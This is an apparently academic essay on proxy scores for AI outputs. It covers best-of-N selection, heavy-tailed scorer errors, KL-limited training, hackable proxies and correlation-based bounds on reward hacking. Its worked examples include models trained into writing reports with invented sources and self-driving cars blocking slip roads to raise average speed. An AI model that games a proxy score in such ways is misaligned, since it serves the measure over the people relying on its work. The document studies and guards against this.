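Most of these studies report pairwise accuracy, but a client with eight reports wants to know how good the chosen one will be. There is a simple answer if true utility and the proxy score follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. Pairwise accuracy is then

p = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

so an accuracy of 75 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71. Under the same assumption, each extra standard deviation of score brings, on average, r standard deviations of utility. The highest of eight scores is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen report is about 1.01 above the mean in utility. A perfect ranking would have gained the full 1.42. At 75 per cent accuracy, then, the client gets 71 per cent of the possible gain, however many reports there are. At 65.0 per cent the share is 45 per cent, and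 at 68.6 per cent it is 55 per cent, so a few points of accuracy can be worth a good deal.

This calculation spreads the mistakes evenly across the pool. Real mistakes may be concentrated, and then, as with the three warehouse reports, the choice depends on where they fall. Eight reports form 28 pairs, and a proxy with 75 per cent accuracy gets 7 of them wrong. Number the reports from 1, the best, to 8, the worst. Each of these orders contains exactly 7 wrong pairs:

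| Proxy's order, highest score first | Report chosen |
|---|---|
| 1, 8, 3, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 | The best |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 1 | The second best |
| 8, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | The worst |

The difficulty of the pairs also matters. A benchmark might contain equal numbers of easy and close pairs, and a judge that gets 95 per cent of the easy ones and 55 per cent of the close ones right will score 75 per cent overall. If the client's eight reports are all of similar quality, the relevant figure is 55 per cent. By the formula, the client would then get only 16 per cent of the possible gain, which is itself smaller when the reports are similar.

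A breakdown of the mistakes is therefore more informative than the accuracy alone. Lu and colleagues break down the roughly 21 per cent of pairs on which their rubric and people disagreed. In 4 per cent of all pairs, the query was unclear and neither document set was clearly better, so the wrong choice probably did the user little harm. Another 10 per cent involved partial satisfaction, and only 7 per cent were what they call genuine misses.

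## Best-of-N selection: how errors among the top scores decide the outcome

A scorer with high pairwise accuracy can still select a poor output if its few mistakes are at the very top of its ranking. Those mistakes matter more as N grows, because the highest-scoring output in a larger pool tends to rank higher among all the outputs the workers could produce.

### Expected utility for each N

Suppose the workers write an endless supply of warehouse reports and the scorer ranks them all. A report's score quantile, u, is the share of reports that score lower, so a report at u = 0.99 outscores 99 per cent of the supply. Let Q(u) be the average true utility of reports at quantile u.

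The client receives the best of N reports. A report at quantile u wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N reports could be the winner, and quantiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the winner's quantile has density N u^(N−1). Averaging Q over this density gives the expected true utility of the winner:

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) sets up the problem this way. Gui and colleagues use the formula to work out when a larger N can make the choice worse.

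The formula uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling them to a fixed range while preserving that order doesn't change its result. Rubric scores always lie between 0 and 1, but this doesn't protect against errors at the top of the ranking.

Rubrics often produce ties, since four yes-or-no criteria allow at most 16 different scores. If the manager breaks ties at random, the formula still holds, with Q averaged over each group of tied outputs. Once a pool contains a report with full marks, the winner's expected utility is the average utility of such reports, and generating more reports cannot raise it.

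### A flaw in the top one per cent

Suppose that every report up to the 99th percentile has a utility equal to its quantile, and that every report above it is worthless. The worthless ones might contain invented figures with convincing sources. Two random reports both come from the lower 99 per cent with probability 0.99², and the scorer orders all those pairs correctly. Its pairwise accuracy is therefore about 98 per cent. The expected utility of its choice is

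V(N) = N/(N + 1) × 0.99^(N+1)

| N | Chance that the winner is worthless | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.51 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.08 |

Expected utility is equally high at N = 9 and N = 10, and lower at every other N. From N = 69 onwards, the scorer does worse than a random pick, even though the winner's average score keeps rising. A test at N = 8, the pool size in ARCANE's experiment, would show a gain of 0.32 but would not reveal the decline at larger N.

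### When one more output can hurt

The effect of adding one output to a pool of N is

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫ uᴺ (1 − u) dQ(u)

The new output changes the choice only if it outscores the current winner. Expected utility then changes by the difference in Q between their two quantiles. The current winner is below a given quantile u with probability uᴺ, and the new output is above u with probability 1 − u, so the choice moves from below u to above it with probability uᴺ(1 − u). This probability is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so the step from 9 outputs to 10 depends mostly on how Q changes around the 90th percentile, and the step from 99 to 100 on how it changes around the 99th.

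If Q never falls, every step is zero or positive, so adding outputs never hurts on average. This requires only the weaker claim that higher-scoring outputs are better on average. V can fall only if Q falls somewhere, but a small dip in Q may not lower V, because rises elsewhere in Q can outweigh it.

Gui and colleagues also prove that V cannot have more turning points than Q. If Q has a single peak, V either has a single peak or always moves in one direction. A developer can then stop at the first N where adding another output brings no improvement.

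V can have more than one turning point, contrary to Khalaf and colleagues' stronger claim that it has at most one for any bounded, non-negative true utility. Suppose the top 0.01 per cent of reports in the example have a perfect utility of 1. Expected utility is then about 0.81 at N = 10, 0.06 at N = 500 and nearly 1 at N = 100,000, so the curve turns twice. A developer who stopped at the first peak would miss the later rise, though few clients would pay for the 100,000 reports needed to reach it.

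### What a very high score reveals

Whether Q falls at the top depends on the scorer's errors. In the simplest model, the score is the true utility plus an independent error. Suppose half the reports have utility 1, half have utility 0, and one of them scores 10. It is either a good report with an error of 9 or a worthless one with an error of 10. The score is strong evidence of quality only if an error of 10 is much rarer than an error of 9.

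The table gives the chance that a report is good under three error distributions, each with a scale of 1: Gaussian (normal), Laplace, and Student's t with three degrees of freedom. Laplace errors become rarer by the same factor with each extra point. Student's t has heavy tails, so extreme errors are much more common than under the other two.

| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
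| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

When scoring errors are heavy-tailed, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of the report's quality.

Gui and colleagues prove the general result for any bounded utility. As N grows, the utility of the selected output approaches the maximum if the errors are Gaussian. With Laplace errors, it levels off between the average and the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average, the same as picking at random. In that case, if selection helps at all, some finite N is best. In the half-and-half example with Student's t errors, the best N is 11.

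In the Gaussian case, when utility varies continuously, the shortfall from the best possible utility shrinks slowly, roughly as 1/√(log N). Halving it requires raising N to the fourth power, for instance from 10 to 10,000.

When errors are heavy-tailed, a more accurate scorer delays the decline in utility but doesn't prevent it. Gui and colleagues simulated utilities with a standard deviation of 1 and errors from a t distribution with 2.5 degrees of freedom. When the correlation between score and utility was 0.5, utility peaked at N = 12 and had fallen by 0.50 at N = 512. When the correlation was 0.95, it peaked at N = 32 and then fell by 0.30. They also show that if a verifier's mistakes are usually small but a tiny share come from a heavy-tailed distribution, that share eventually determines which output is selected.

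Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had already found a similar division while studying training on a proxy reward. They examined how the average utility of outputs scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises without limit. If utility has no upper limit and the errors are independent and light-tailed enough, this average also grows without limit. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than utility, this average returns to the average for all outputs.

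Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a chat model, which suggests that its errors are light-tailed. But a sample of this size contains very little information about outputs rarer than one in 16,000.

### When bad outputs have the larger errors

Kwa and colleagues write that the assumption that errors are independent of utility seems to be violated in practice, and they show what can go wrong. In their example, utility follows a standard normal distribution. The score is exact for outputs with a utility above 1 or below −1, while the mediocre outputs in between have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. Although the errors average zero at every level of utility, nearly all the outputs with extremely high scores are mediocre, because a true utility of 6 is far rarer than an error of that size.

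Scoring errors could easily be larger for bad outputs. A verifier may score good reports consistently but bad ones erratically, failing most of them and giving high marks to the occasional one that sounds convincing. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on utility, the highest scorers eventually come from the utility level with the widest spread as N grows. If that is the lowest level, best-of-N selection eventually chooses the worst outputs.

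Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out the case where every answer is either right or wrong. Best-of-N selection succeeds if the top score among the right answers beats the top score among the wrong ones. For N = 2, the chance of success is

p² + 2p(1 − p)A

where p is the share of answers that are right and A is the probability that a right answer outscores a wrong one. This exceeds p exactly when A is above one half. Pairwise accuracy therefore determines whether the second sample helps, but for large N the outcome depends on the tails of the two score distributions.

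Suppose that scores are normal, with mean μc and standard deviation σc for right answers and μw and σw for wrong ones. The top score among n draws from a normal distribution is very roughly its mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, the wrong ones eventually catch up. Setting the two top scores equal gives the turnover point:

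n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

With a gap of 1 between the means and standard deviations of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, n* is about 7. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000. The value of n* is so sensitive to the standard deviations that small errors in estimating them would make it useless for setting N.

The formula is also a rough approximation at small N. In the first case, if half the answers are right, the expected top scores of the right and wrong answers are equal in a pool of about 54. At that size, selection does no better than picking at random, so the best N must be smaller. Yano and colleagues describe n* as a crossover scale and do not claim it is the optimum.

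They also propose using the formula without any labels, by fitting two normal curves to the scores in a pool and treating the one with the higher mean as the scores of the right answers. This assumes that the scorer gives right answers higher scores on average, which the scores alone cannot confirm. If it scores confident nonsense higher instead, the method will treat the nonsense as right.

### How often selection fails in practice

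To produce a downturn deliberately, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and used a reward model's scores as the proxy. They set each response's true utility equal to its proxy score, except at the top of the scale, where they made utility fall as the score rose. As N increased, true utility rose and then fell. This confirms the mechanism but doesn't measure how often real scorers have such a flaw.

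Gui and colleagues tested whether accuracy falls as N grows when the reward models are unaltered. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, generated 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics benchmarks, MATH-500 and GSM8K, and four reward models scored them. No decline was statistically significant when the reward models were given both the question and the answer. The one significant decline occurred when they were given only the answer, with Tulu-3 8B as the scorer on MATH-500. Accuracy there peaked at N = 4 and was 6.0 percentage points lower at N = 256.

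The top of Tulu's ranking had the flaw that the formula requires. Its highest-scoring 1 per cent of answers were right 5.4 percentage points more often than the average answer when the question was visible, but 3.1 points less often when it was hidden.

A change in chat format may have impaired the reward model more than the missing question did. In the failing test, the answer had also moved into the part of the format meant for the user's message. When Gui and colleagues put a fixed placeholder where the question had been, the decline shrank to 0.8 points, which is not statistically significant.

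They also used PPE, a public collection with 32 answers per prompt from four language models. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top eighth of the ranking was less accurate than the pool as a whole. All six involved MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

Accuracy clearly rose and then fell for only one of the six, Eurus-RM-7B. It peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 points lower at N = 32. Three others made selection worse from the start, and by N = 32 their accuracy was 7.6 to 17.1 points below that of a random pick. The losses for the remaining two were smaller and less certain.

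These failures differ from the worked example, where pairwise accuracy was 98 per cent. The six reward models had pairwise accuracies between 39 and 54 per cent on the programming task, so an ordinary accuracy check would have exposed the failures. Gui and colleagues tested how well each measure predicted where a lower N would help, using the area under the ROC curve. The area was 0.983 for accuracy at the top of the ranking and 0.972 for pairwise accuracy, a difference that is not statistically significant. A measure based only on the spread of the top scores did poorly, at 0.355. Scorers that were excellent overall but bad at the top appeared in their simulations, but not in the public data.

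The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13 per cent longer than other wrong programs. They more often had documentation and explanations, but less often had examples or tests. This comparison does not prove that these features caused the high scores, but a rubric that gives points for clear explanation could also overrate wrong outputs that are well explained.

The flaw also depended on which model wrote the programs. The eighth that Eurus scored highest was 13.0 points more accurate than average for programs by Llama 3 8B, but 12.7 points less accurate for programs by Claude 3 Haiku. A developer who changes the worker models or their instructions therefore needs to test the scorer again.

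All four models that wrote the PPE answers date from 2024, and none of the scorers was a rubric. The results suggest that bad choices among the top scores are uncommon when reward models score up to 32 candidates, but it is unknown how common they are with learned rubrics.

### Capping the number of outputs

A developer who has correctness labels for some outputs can use them to look for a safe N. Gui and colleagues split the PPE prompts into two halves. If the top eighth of the ranking was less accurate than average in one half, they chose the N that worked best in that half, up to 32. Otherwise they kept N at 32. They measured the effect on the other half, so that a cap that had worked only by chance would not be counted as an improvement.

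The rule raised accuracy over always using N = 32 by 0.9 points on average across all 65 combinations, and by 9.2 points in the six with a bad top eighth. The average gain was small because most combinations needed no cap.

A labelled pool of 32 outputs is enough to estimate V(N) for every N up to 32, by averaging over all the smaller pools that could be drawn from it. It cannot show that a larger N is safe. If utility lies between 0 and 1, a flaw confined to the top share δ of outputs changes V(N) by at most

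1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ

For a flaw in the top one in 10,000 outputs, this limit is 0.003 at N = 32 and 0.63 at N = 10,000. A difference of 0.003 is too small to notice, but one of 0.63 could ruin the selection. Gui and colleagues prove that for any curve a developer measures up to some N, another curve exists that is almost identical up to that point but later loses the whole benefit of selection.

### How much selection a set of comparisons can support

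Comparing best-of-N selection with other ways of optimising a score requires a common measure of how hard each one pushes. Researchers usually use the KL divergence between the distribution of chosen outputs and that of single outputs. For best-of-N selection, this follows from the density of the winner's quantile. The average of log(N u^(N−1)) over that density is log N plus N − 1 times the average of log u, which is −1/N. The result is

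KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The KL divergence is 1.4 for N = 10, 3.2 for N = 64 and 8.0 for N = 8,192. These values are exact, up to rounding, if no scores tie. They are the same for a good scorer as for a bad one, so the KL divergence measures how selective the choice was, not whether it was good.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes with this quantity. Human labels would have cost too much, so they had one reward model, the "gold" model, stand in for people. They trained proxy reward models on its judgments, optimised outputs against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gain in gold reward with

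- d(α − βd) for best-of-N selection
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the size of the proxy model and the amount of data. Here α sets the initial gain and β determines how soon the proxy's errors take over. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or N of about 147.

These formulas summarize data, and other curves may fit nearly as well. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the second formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, but a quadratic in d fit about as well. Kwa and colleagues point out that independent, light-tailed errors would not produce these declines. Since the open reward models they examined appeared to have light tails, they suspect that the proxies' errors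 depend on utility.

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) )

In their model, the true rewards of possible outputs are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the outputs is relevant to any one prompt. They prove that the gain over a random pick is at most

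σ √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Each part of the minimum comes from a separate limit. A small K prevents the selection from concentrating on the rare outputs that are far above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give the scorer no information about other outputs, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM.

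The developer should therefore let K grow with log(pM). A smaller K leaves information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one brings no further gain and may select outputs for the scorer's errors. For best-of-N selection, K is close to log N − 1, so N should grow at most in proportion to M. Aouad and colleagues show that such gains are possible by constructing a selection rule that uses log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). Under that rule, N would grow only with the square root of M. A hundred times as many comparisons would therefore justify between 10 and 100 times as many outputs.

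The gains from extra data are small. When data is the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons, M, to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues followed the experimental design of Gao and colleagues with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the preferences, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, Aouad and colleagues chose the N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold reward. A linear function of √(log M) explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in this peak reward.

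The evidence for the square root is weaker than that range suggests. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted about equally well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), and slightly better with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies, the square root fitted significantly better when the labels had no noise. Larger data sets also had more prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest covered only two prompts. Some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts. In practice, a developer cannot use the gold reward to choose N.

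For a learned rubric, the formula is at most a rough guide. The model behind it assumes that a scorer has no information beyond its M comparisons, but ARCANE's manager starts with a good deal of information about what makes a business report useful. It could therefore rank reports well after only a few remarks from the client. It still depends on those remarks for this client's particular needs, and a larger pool contains more reports that satisfy the rubric but miss something the client never mentioned. The same short conversation is therefore a much weaker basis for choosing a report when N is 800 than when N is 8.

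### Choosing less greedily

Instead of capping N, a developer can limit how strongly the selection favours the top score. In soft best-of-N selection, the developer draws one of the N outputs at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is zero, every output is equally likely, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. Unlike ordinary best-of-N, soft best-of-N depends on the sizes of the scores, not just their order, unless the developer first converts them to ranks.

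In the experiment with reversed top scores, Khalaf and colleagues found that a well-chosen λ could raise true utility by about 10 per cent compared with ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50, even when only the top 5 per cent of scores were wrong. HedgeTune, their procedure for choosing λ, needs true scores for a sample of outputs. On the PPE pools, Gui and colleagues tried a rank-based version, which raised accuracy by 0.7 points overall and 9.2 points in the six bad combinations, about as much as the cap did.

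*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that best-of-N selection can be suboptimal in general and proposes an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism. Best-of-N is optimistic because it picks the highest score without allowing for error, although that score is the most likely to be inflated by a large error. A pessimistic rule discounts very high scores that have little evidence to support them. According to Gui and colleagues, the performance of InferenceTimePessimism does not decline as N grows.

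A simple rule shows why caution of this kind can help. Suppose the developer discards the lowest-scoring four fifths of a large pool, then draws from the rest with a probability that rises linearly from zero at the 80th percentile to ten times the original probability at the top. However large the pool, no output becomes more than ten times as likely as it was before. In the example with the worthless top 1 per cent, the expected utility is 0.84, higher than best-of-N selection achieves at any N.

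This caution lowers expected utility when the scorer is right. If the top 1 per cent were as good as their scores, the same rule would give an expected utility of 0.93, compared with 0.98 for best-of-64. The developer therefore has to decide how far to trust the top scores, which again requires labelled outputs or an assumption about the size of the errors. Gui and colleagues could not include InferenceTimePessimism in their comparison because the PPE data lacks the output probabilities the method needs.

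## Training on the score: why the right order is not always enough

Best-of-N selection chooses among a language model's outputs without changing the model. Training on the score changes the model's policy, which is its probability of writing each possible output for each task, so that it writes high-scoring outputs more often. Training compares policies by their average score, and a proxy that ranks every output correctly can still put these averages in the wrong order.

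### When averages reverse the order

Suppose a developer has two models that write warehouse reports. The steady model always writes a report with a utility of 0.5. The erratic model writes a worthless report half the time and a report with a utility of 0.9 the other half. The proxy is the square of true utility, so it ranks every pair of reports correctly.

| Model | Utility of its reports | Average utility | Average score |
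|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Erratic | 0 or 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.405 |

The steady model serves the client better on average, but the erratic model has the higher average score. Squaring shrinks a middling utility much more than a high one, so the average score gives too much weight to the erratic model's good reports.

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, first published in 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences over gambles, in which a person receives each of several outcomes with a known probability. If those preferences meet certain conditions, there is a utility function whose average ranks the gambles as the person does. The only transformations that always preserve this ranking are positive linear ones, which multiply every utility by the same positive number and add the same constant.

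The client's marks of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30 for reports A, B and C show why. If these are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the client is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with an 11 in 12 chance of A and a 1 in 12 chance of C. A score that ranks all gambles correctly must therefore place B eleven twelfths of the way from C to A. The same argument fixes the position of every other report, so a graph of score against utility must be a straight line.

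The strict verifier ranked the three reports correctly, but it places B only four fifths of the way from C to A. So a model that writes A 85 per cent of the time and C the rest has a higher average strict score than a model that always writes B (0.41 against 0.40), but a lower average utility (0.81 against 0.85).

A ranking of the reports cannot settle such comparisons. We also need to know how large the differences are, perhaps by asking the client which gambles they would accept. Masters and colleagues define U* as an ordinal utility, in which only the order of the numbers has meaning, but ARCANE's objective is to maximise the average of U*. With an ordinal utility, that average has no fixed meaning. For example, utility and its square rank the reports identically, but the model with the higher average utility has the lower average squared utility.

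### Whether the best policy stays the same

According to Masters and colleagues, "optimizing this proxy yields the same optimal policy as optimizing the true utility" if the proxy ranks outputs in the same order as true utility. This is correct when a policy can put all its probability on one output for each task. The policy's average score is then highest only if it always writes a top-scoring output, and the top-scoring outputs are the same under the proxy and true utility.

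Sun and colleagues likewise argue that replacing the reward with a monotonic transformation of it "won't affect optimization results". They have in mind sampling several outputs and picking one, and contextual bandits, where a system chooses one action for each situation. Their argument holds if the system is free to choose the best action every time.

Developers who train language models usually restrict that freedom. They penalise KL divergence from the original model, partly to preserve what it has already learned. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use a standard formula for the ideal result of such training:

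π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(u(y)/γ)

Here π₀(y) is the original probability of output y, u(y) is its score and γ is the strength of the penalty. Every output that was possible before remains possible, and the gap between two outputs' scores determines how far their relative probabilities shift.

Suppose the original model writes A, B and C equally often, and the developer allows a KL divergence of 0.25. The table compares ideal training on the client's marks with ideal training on the scores 100, 7 and 0, which put the outputs in the same order.

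| Policy | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.68 |
| Trained on 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30 | 52% | 43% | 5% | 0.85 |
| Trained on 100, 7 and 0 | 68% | 17% | 15% | 0.80 |

The scores of 100, 7 and 0 make B look almost as bad as C. Training on them uses much of the allowed change to replace B with A, a tiny improvement, and leaves three times as many bad reports.

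Both trained models are still better than the original. Ideal training never lowers average utility if the proxy preserves order. The formula multiplies each output's probability by a factor that rises with its score, and therefore with its utility, so probability moves from worse outputs to better ones. A weaker penalty shifts more probability this way. However, training on an order-preserving proxy may improve average utility less than the KL limit allows.

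The guarantee assumes that training can adjust the probability of each output separately. A real model has a limited number of parameters, and an update that improves some outputs can make others worse. If training can in practice produce only the steady model or the erratic one, choosing by the squared score gives the erratic one.

The problem remains even if the models are deterministic, so that each always writes the same output for the same task. Suppose two tasks are equally common, and one model achieves a utility of 0.5 on both, while another achieves 0 on the first and 0.9 on the second. Their averages are the same as those of the steady and erratic models, and squaring reverses their order in the same way.

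Scores for different tasks therefore need a common scale. In their appendix, Masters and colleagues note that a scorer fitted to picks from lists recovers utility only up to a scale and a constant for each list, and that neither affects selection. They can affect training, since a task whose scores are stretched counts for more than it should. GSPO, which trains ARCANE's manager, removes differences of scale and level by standardising the returns for each task. But this also gives a task whose returns barely differ as much weight as one whose returns differ widely, and it doesn't correct a score that is nonlinear in utility.

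### Best-of-N, resampling and search

ARCANE does not train its workers on the rubric score, but two of the uses it suggests for the score, resampling and guided search, also require more than ranking outputs correctly.

| Use | What the scores must get right |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N selection | Which output is best |
| Resampling in proportion to score | The ratios between scores |
| Guiding a search | The prospects of unfinished drafts |

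Resampling requires even more of a score than comparing averages does, because adding a constant to every score changes the result. If three reports score 3, 2 and 1, adding ten to each score lowers the chance of returning report A, the highest scorer, from 50 to 36 per cent. A score of zero therefore has to mean that an output should never be returned.

The strict verifier does better in best-of-3 selection, but the lenient one does better in resampling. Resampling with the strict verifier returns the poor report C 19 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent with either the client's own marks or the lenient verifier, even though the lenient verifier ranks A and B in the wrong order. The average utility is 0.79 with the lenient verifier and 0.77 with the strict one.

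A search builds a report in steps and keeps only the most promising drafts at each step. The value of a draft depends on the reports it could become, but the rubric's criteria are meant for finished reports. Every two-page draft meets the ten-page limit, however long the final report will be. A draft fails the recommendation criterion if its author leaves recommendations until the end. A search based on these scores would favour drafts that make a recommendation on the first page, and it could not bring back a better draft it had already dropped.

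The value of a draft also depends on what the search does next. Suppose one draft always leads to a report with a utility of 0.5, and another is equally likely to lead to 0 or 0.9. If the search completes each draft once, the first draft is better. If it completes each draft twice and keeps the better report, the second draft has an expected utility of 0.675 and the first still has 0.5. No fixed ranking of the two drafts is right in both cases, even if the rubric scores every finished report perfectly.

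### Unhackable proxies

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe for comparing policies. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy can have a higher average proxy reward than another but a lower average true reward. Otherwise, the proxy is unhackable. Squared utility ranks individual reports correctly, but it is hackable when a developer can choose between the steady and erratic models.

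A proxy that gives every policy the same average score is trivially unhackable, but useless. Skalse and colleagues proved that useful unhackable proxies are very rare. If the set of policies contains an open region, meaning that some policy can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set, then two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set identically.

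A model that can write only A, B or C shows why. Each policy is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for always writing A, always B and always C. Policies with the same average utility lie on a straight line, because the average is a sum of utilities weighted by probabilities, and the lines for different averages are parallel. Policies with the same average score also lie on parallel lines. If the two sets of lines run at different angles, then from any point inside the triangle there is a direction in which average score rises and average utility falls. Average score and average utility rank every pair of policies the same way only if the score is a positive linear transformation of utility.

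Leaving out bad policies doesn't help. The set of policies within a small margin of the best proxy reward still contains an open region, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies. Any such region, however small, has room for a policy change that raises the proxy reward while lowering true utility.

A proxy can be unhackable on a finite set of policies if the set leaves out every policy that would cause a reversal. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It ignores the kitchen, so it treats some unequal plans as equal, but it never ranks a worse plan above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

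They also stated that every finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently has a non-trivial unhackable proxy whose ranking differs from the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies, drawn as points as in the triangle, must not all lie on one line. Along a line, any average that isn't constant steadily rises or falls, so two non-trivial rewards agree about every pair of policies or about none.

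The same paper extends the theory to world models, which are an AI system's predictions of how its environment will respond to its actions. A system with the right reward but imperfect predictions can also rank two policies in the wrong order. The paper shows that such reversals are essentially unavoidable in large sets of policies. It also shows that the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward in a finite set of policies do not guarantee a safe world model.

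Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem supports the claim about hackability, since a learned reward will hardly ever be an exact linear transformation of the true one, but it doesn't establish that optimization is unsafe. A learned reward is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and training may never move from the better policy to the worse. For example, squared utility is hackable, but ideal training on it with a KL penalty never lowers average utility.

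They acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. The definition counts mostly harmless cases as hackable, such as when a complicated policy has a low proxy reward and a high true reward but training would never discover it. They suggest that later definitions could ignore small differences in true reward or account for how likely training is to reach each policy.

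### Small errors and large losses

A learned score will also put some outputs in the wrong order. Developers usually check how often or how badly it errs on outputs from the original model, but a small average error on those outputs can still allow a large loss of true utility after training.

Suppose the utilities of ordinary reports are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and the score matches them exactly. One report in 10,000 cites invented sources, and it has a utility of 0 but a score of 1. The average error is 0.0001, and the score orders 99.98 per cent of pairs correctly. Training on this score with no limit would still produce a model that writes only reports with invented sources.

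A KL penalty does not reliably prevent this. With γ at 1/16, the ideal policy has a KL divergence of about 1.4 and invents sources in 17 per cent of its reports. Its average score rises from 0.50 to 0.62, while average utility falls from 0.50 to 0.45. Best-of-10 selection has the same KL divergence, but it would return a report with invented sources only about once in a thousand tasks. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on the size of the gaps between them. Reports with invented sources score 1 and the best ordinary reports score 0.6, so training makes these rare reports much more common.

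*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a 2024 paper by Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues, proves that a sufficiently small expected error guarantees a trained policy close to the best one. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic distributions of test data on which a reward model can achieve that error and still lead to a bad policy. The paper also shows that similar problems persist when training penalizes moving away from the original policy. A developer therefore cannot use the average error alone to decide how much training is safe. That also depends on how rare the badly scored outputs are and how easily training can make them common.

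### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition that more proxies can satisfy. The proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the language model before training. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower average true reward than the base policy. A trained model can therefore fall short of the best possible one without hacking the reward, as long as it is no worse on average than the model the developer started with.

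One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true aim is to shorten journeys, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when the self-driving cars imitate human driving. After training on average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while everyone behind them waited indefinitely.

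The guarantee applies to any trained policy that never does anything the base policy could not have done. It uses the chi-squared divergence, χ², which for a language model writing one output per task is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the trained model's outputs, minus 1. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²) )

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder that has variance 1 − r² and is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits how much a policy at a given χ² can gain from the remainder alone. If the proxy gain exceeds that limit, the true reward must have risen too.

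A correlation of 0.71 between the proxy and true utility corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 75 per cent if the two are jointly normal. At a χ² of 1, the proxy can rise by at most one standard deviation. If it does, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.41 standard deviations at this correlation. If the proxy rises by only 0.7 standard deviations, the formula does not guarantee any gain.

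Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose training on the proxy minus a penalty of λ√χ². Here λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a better proxy needs a smaller penalty. The example of the invented sources shows why they use χ² instead of KL. The policy that invented sources in 17 per cent of its reports had a KL divergence of only 1.4 but a χ² of about 280, because it made reports with invented sources some 1,700 times as common. For that policy, the formula allows for a fall in true reward of about 0.8 standard deviations, almost exactly the fall that occurs.

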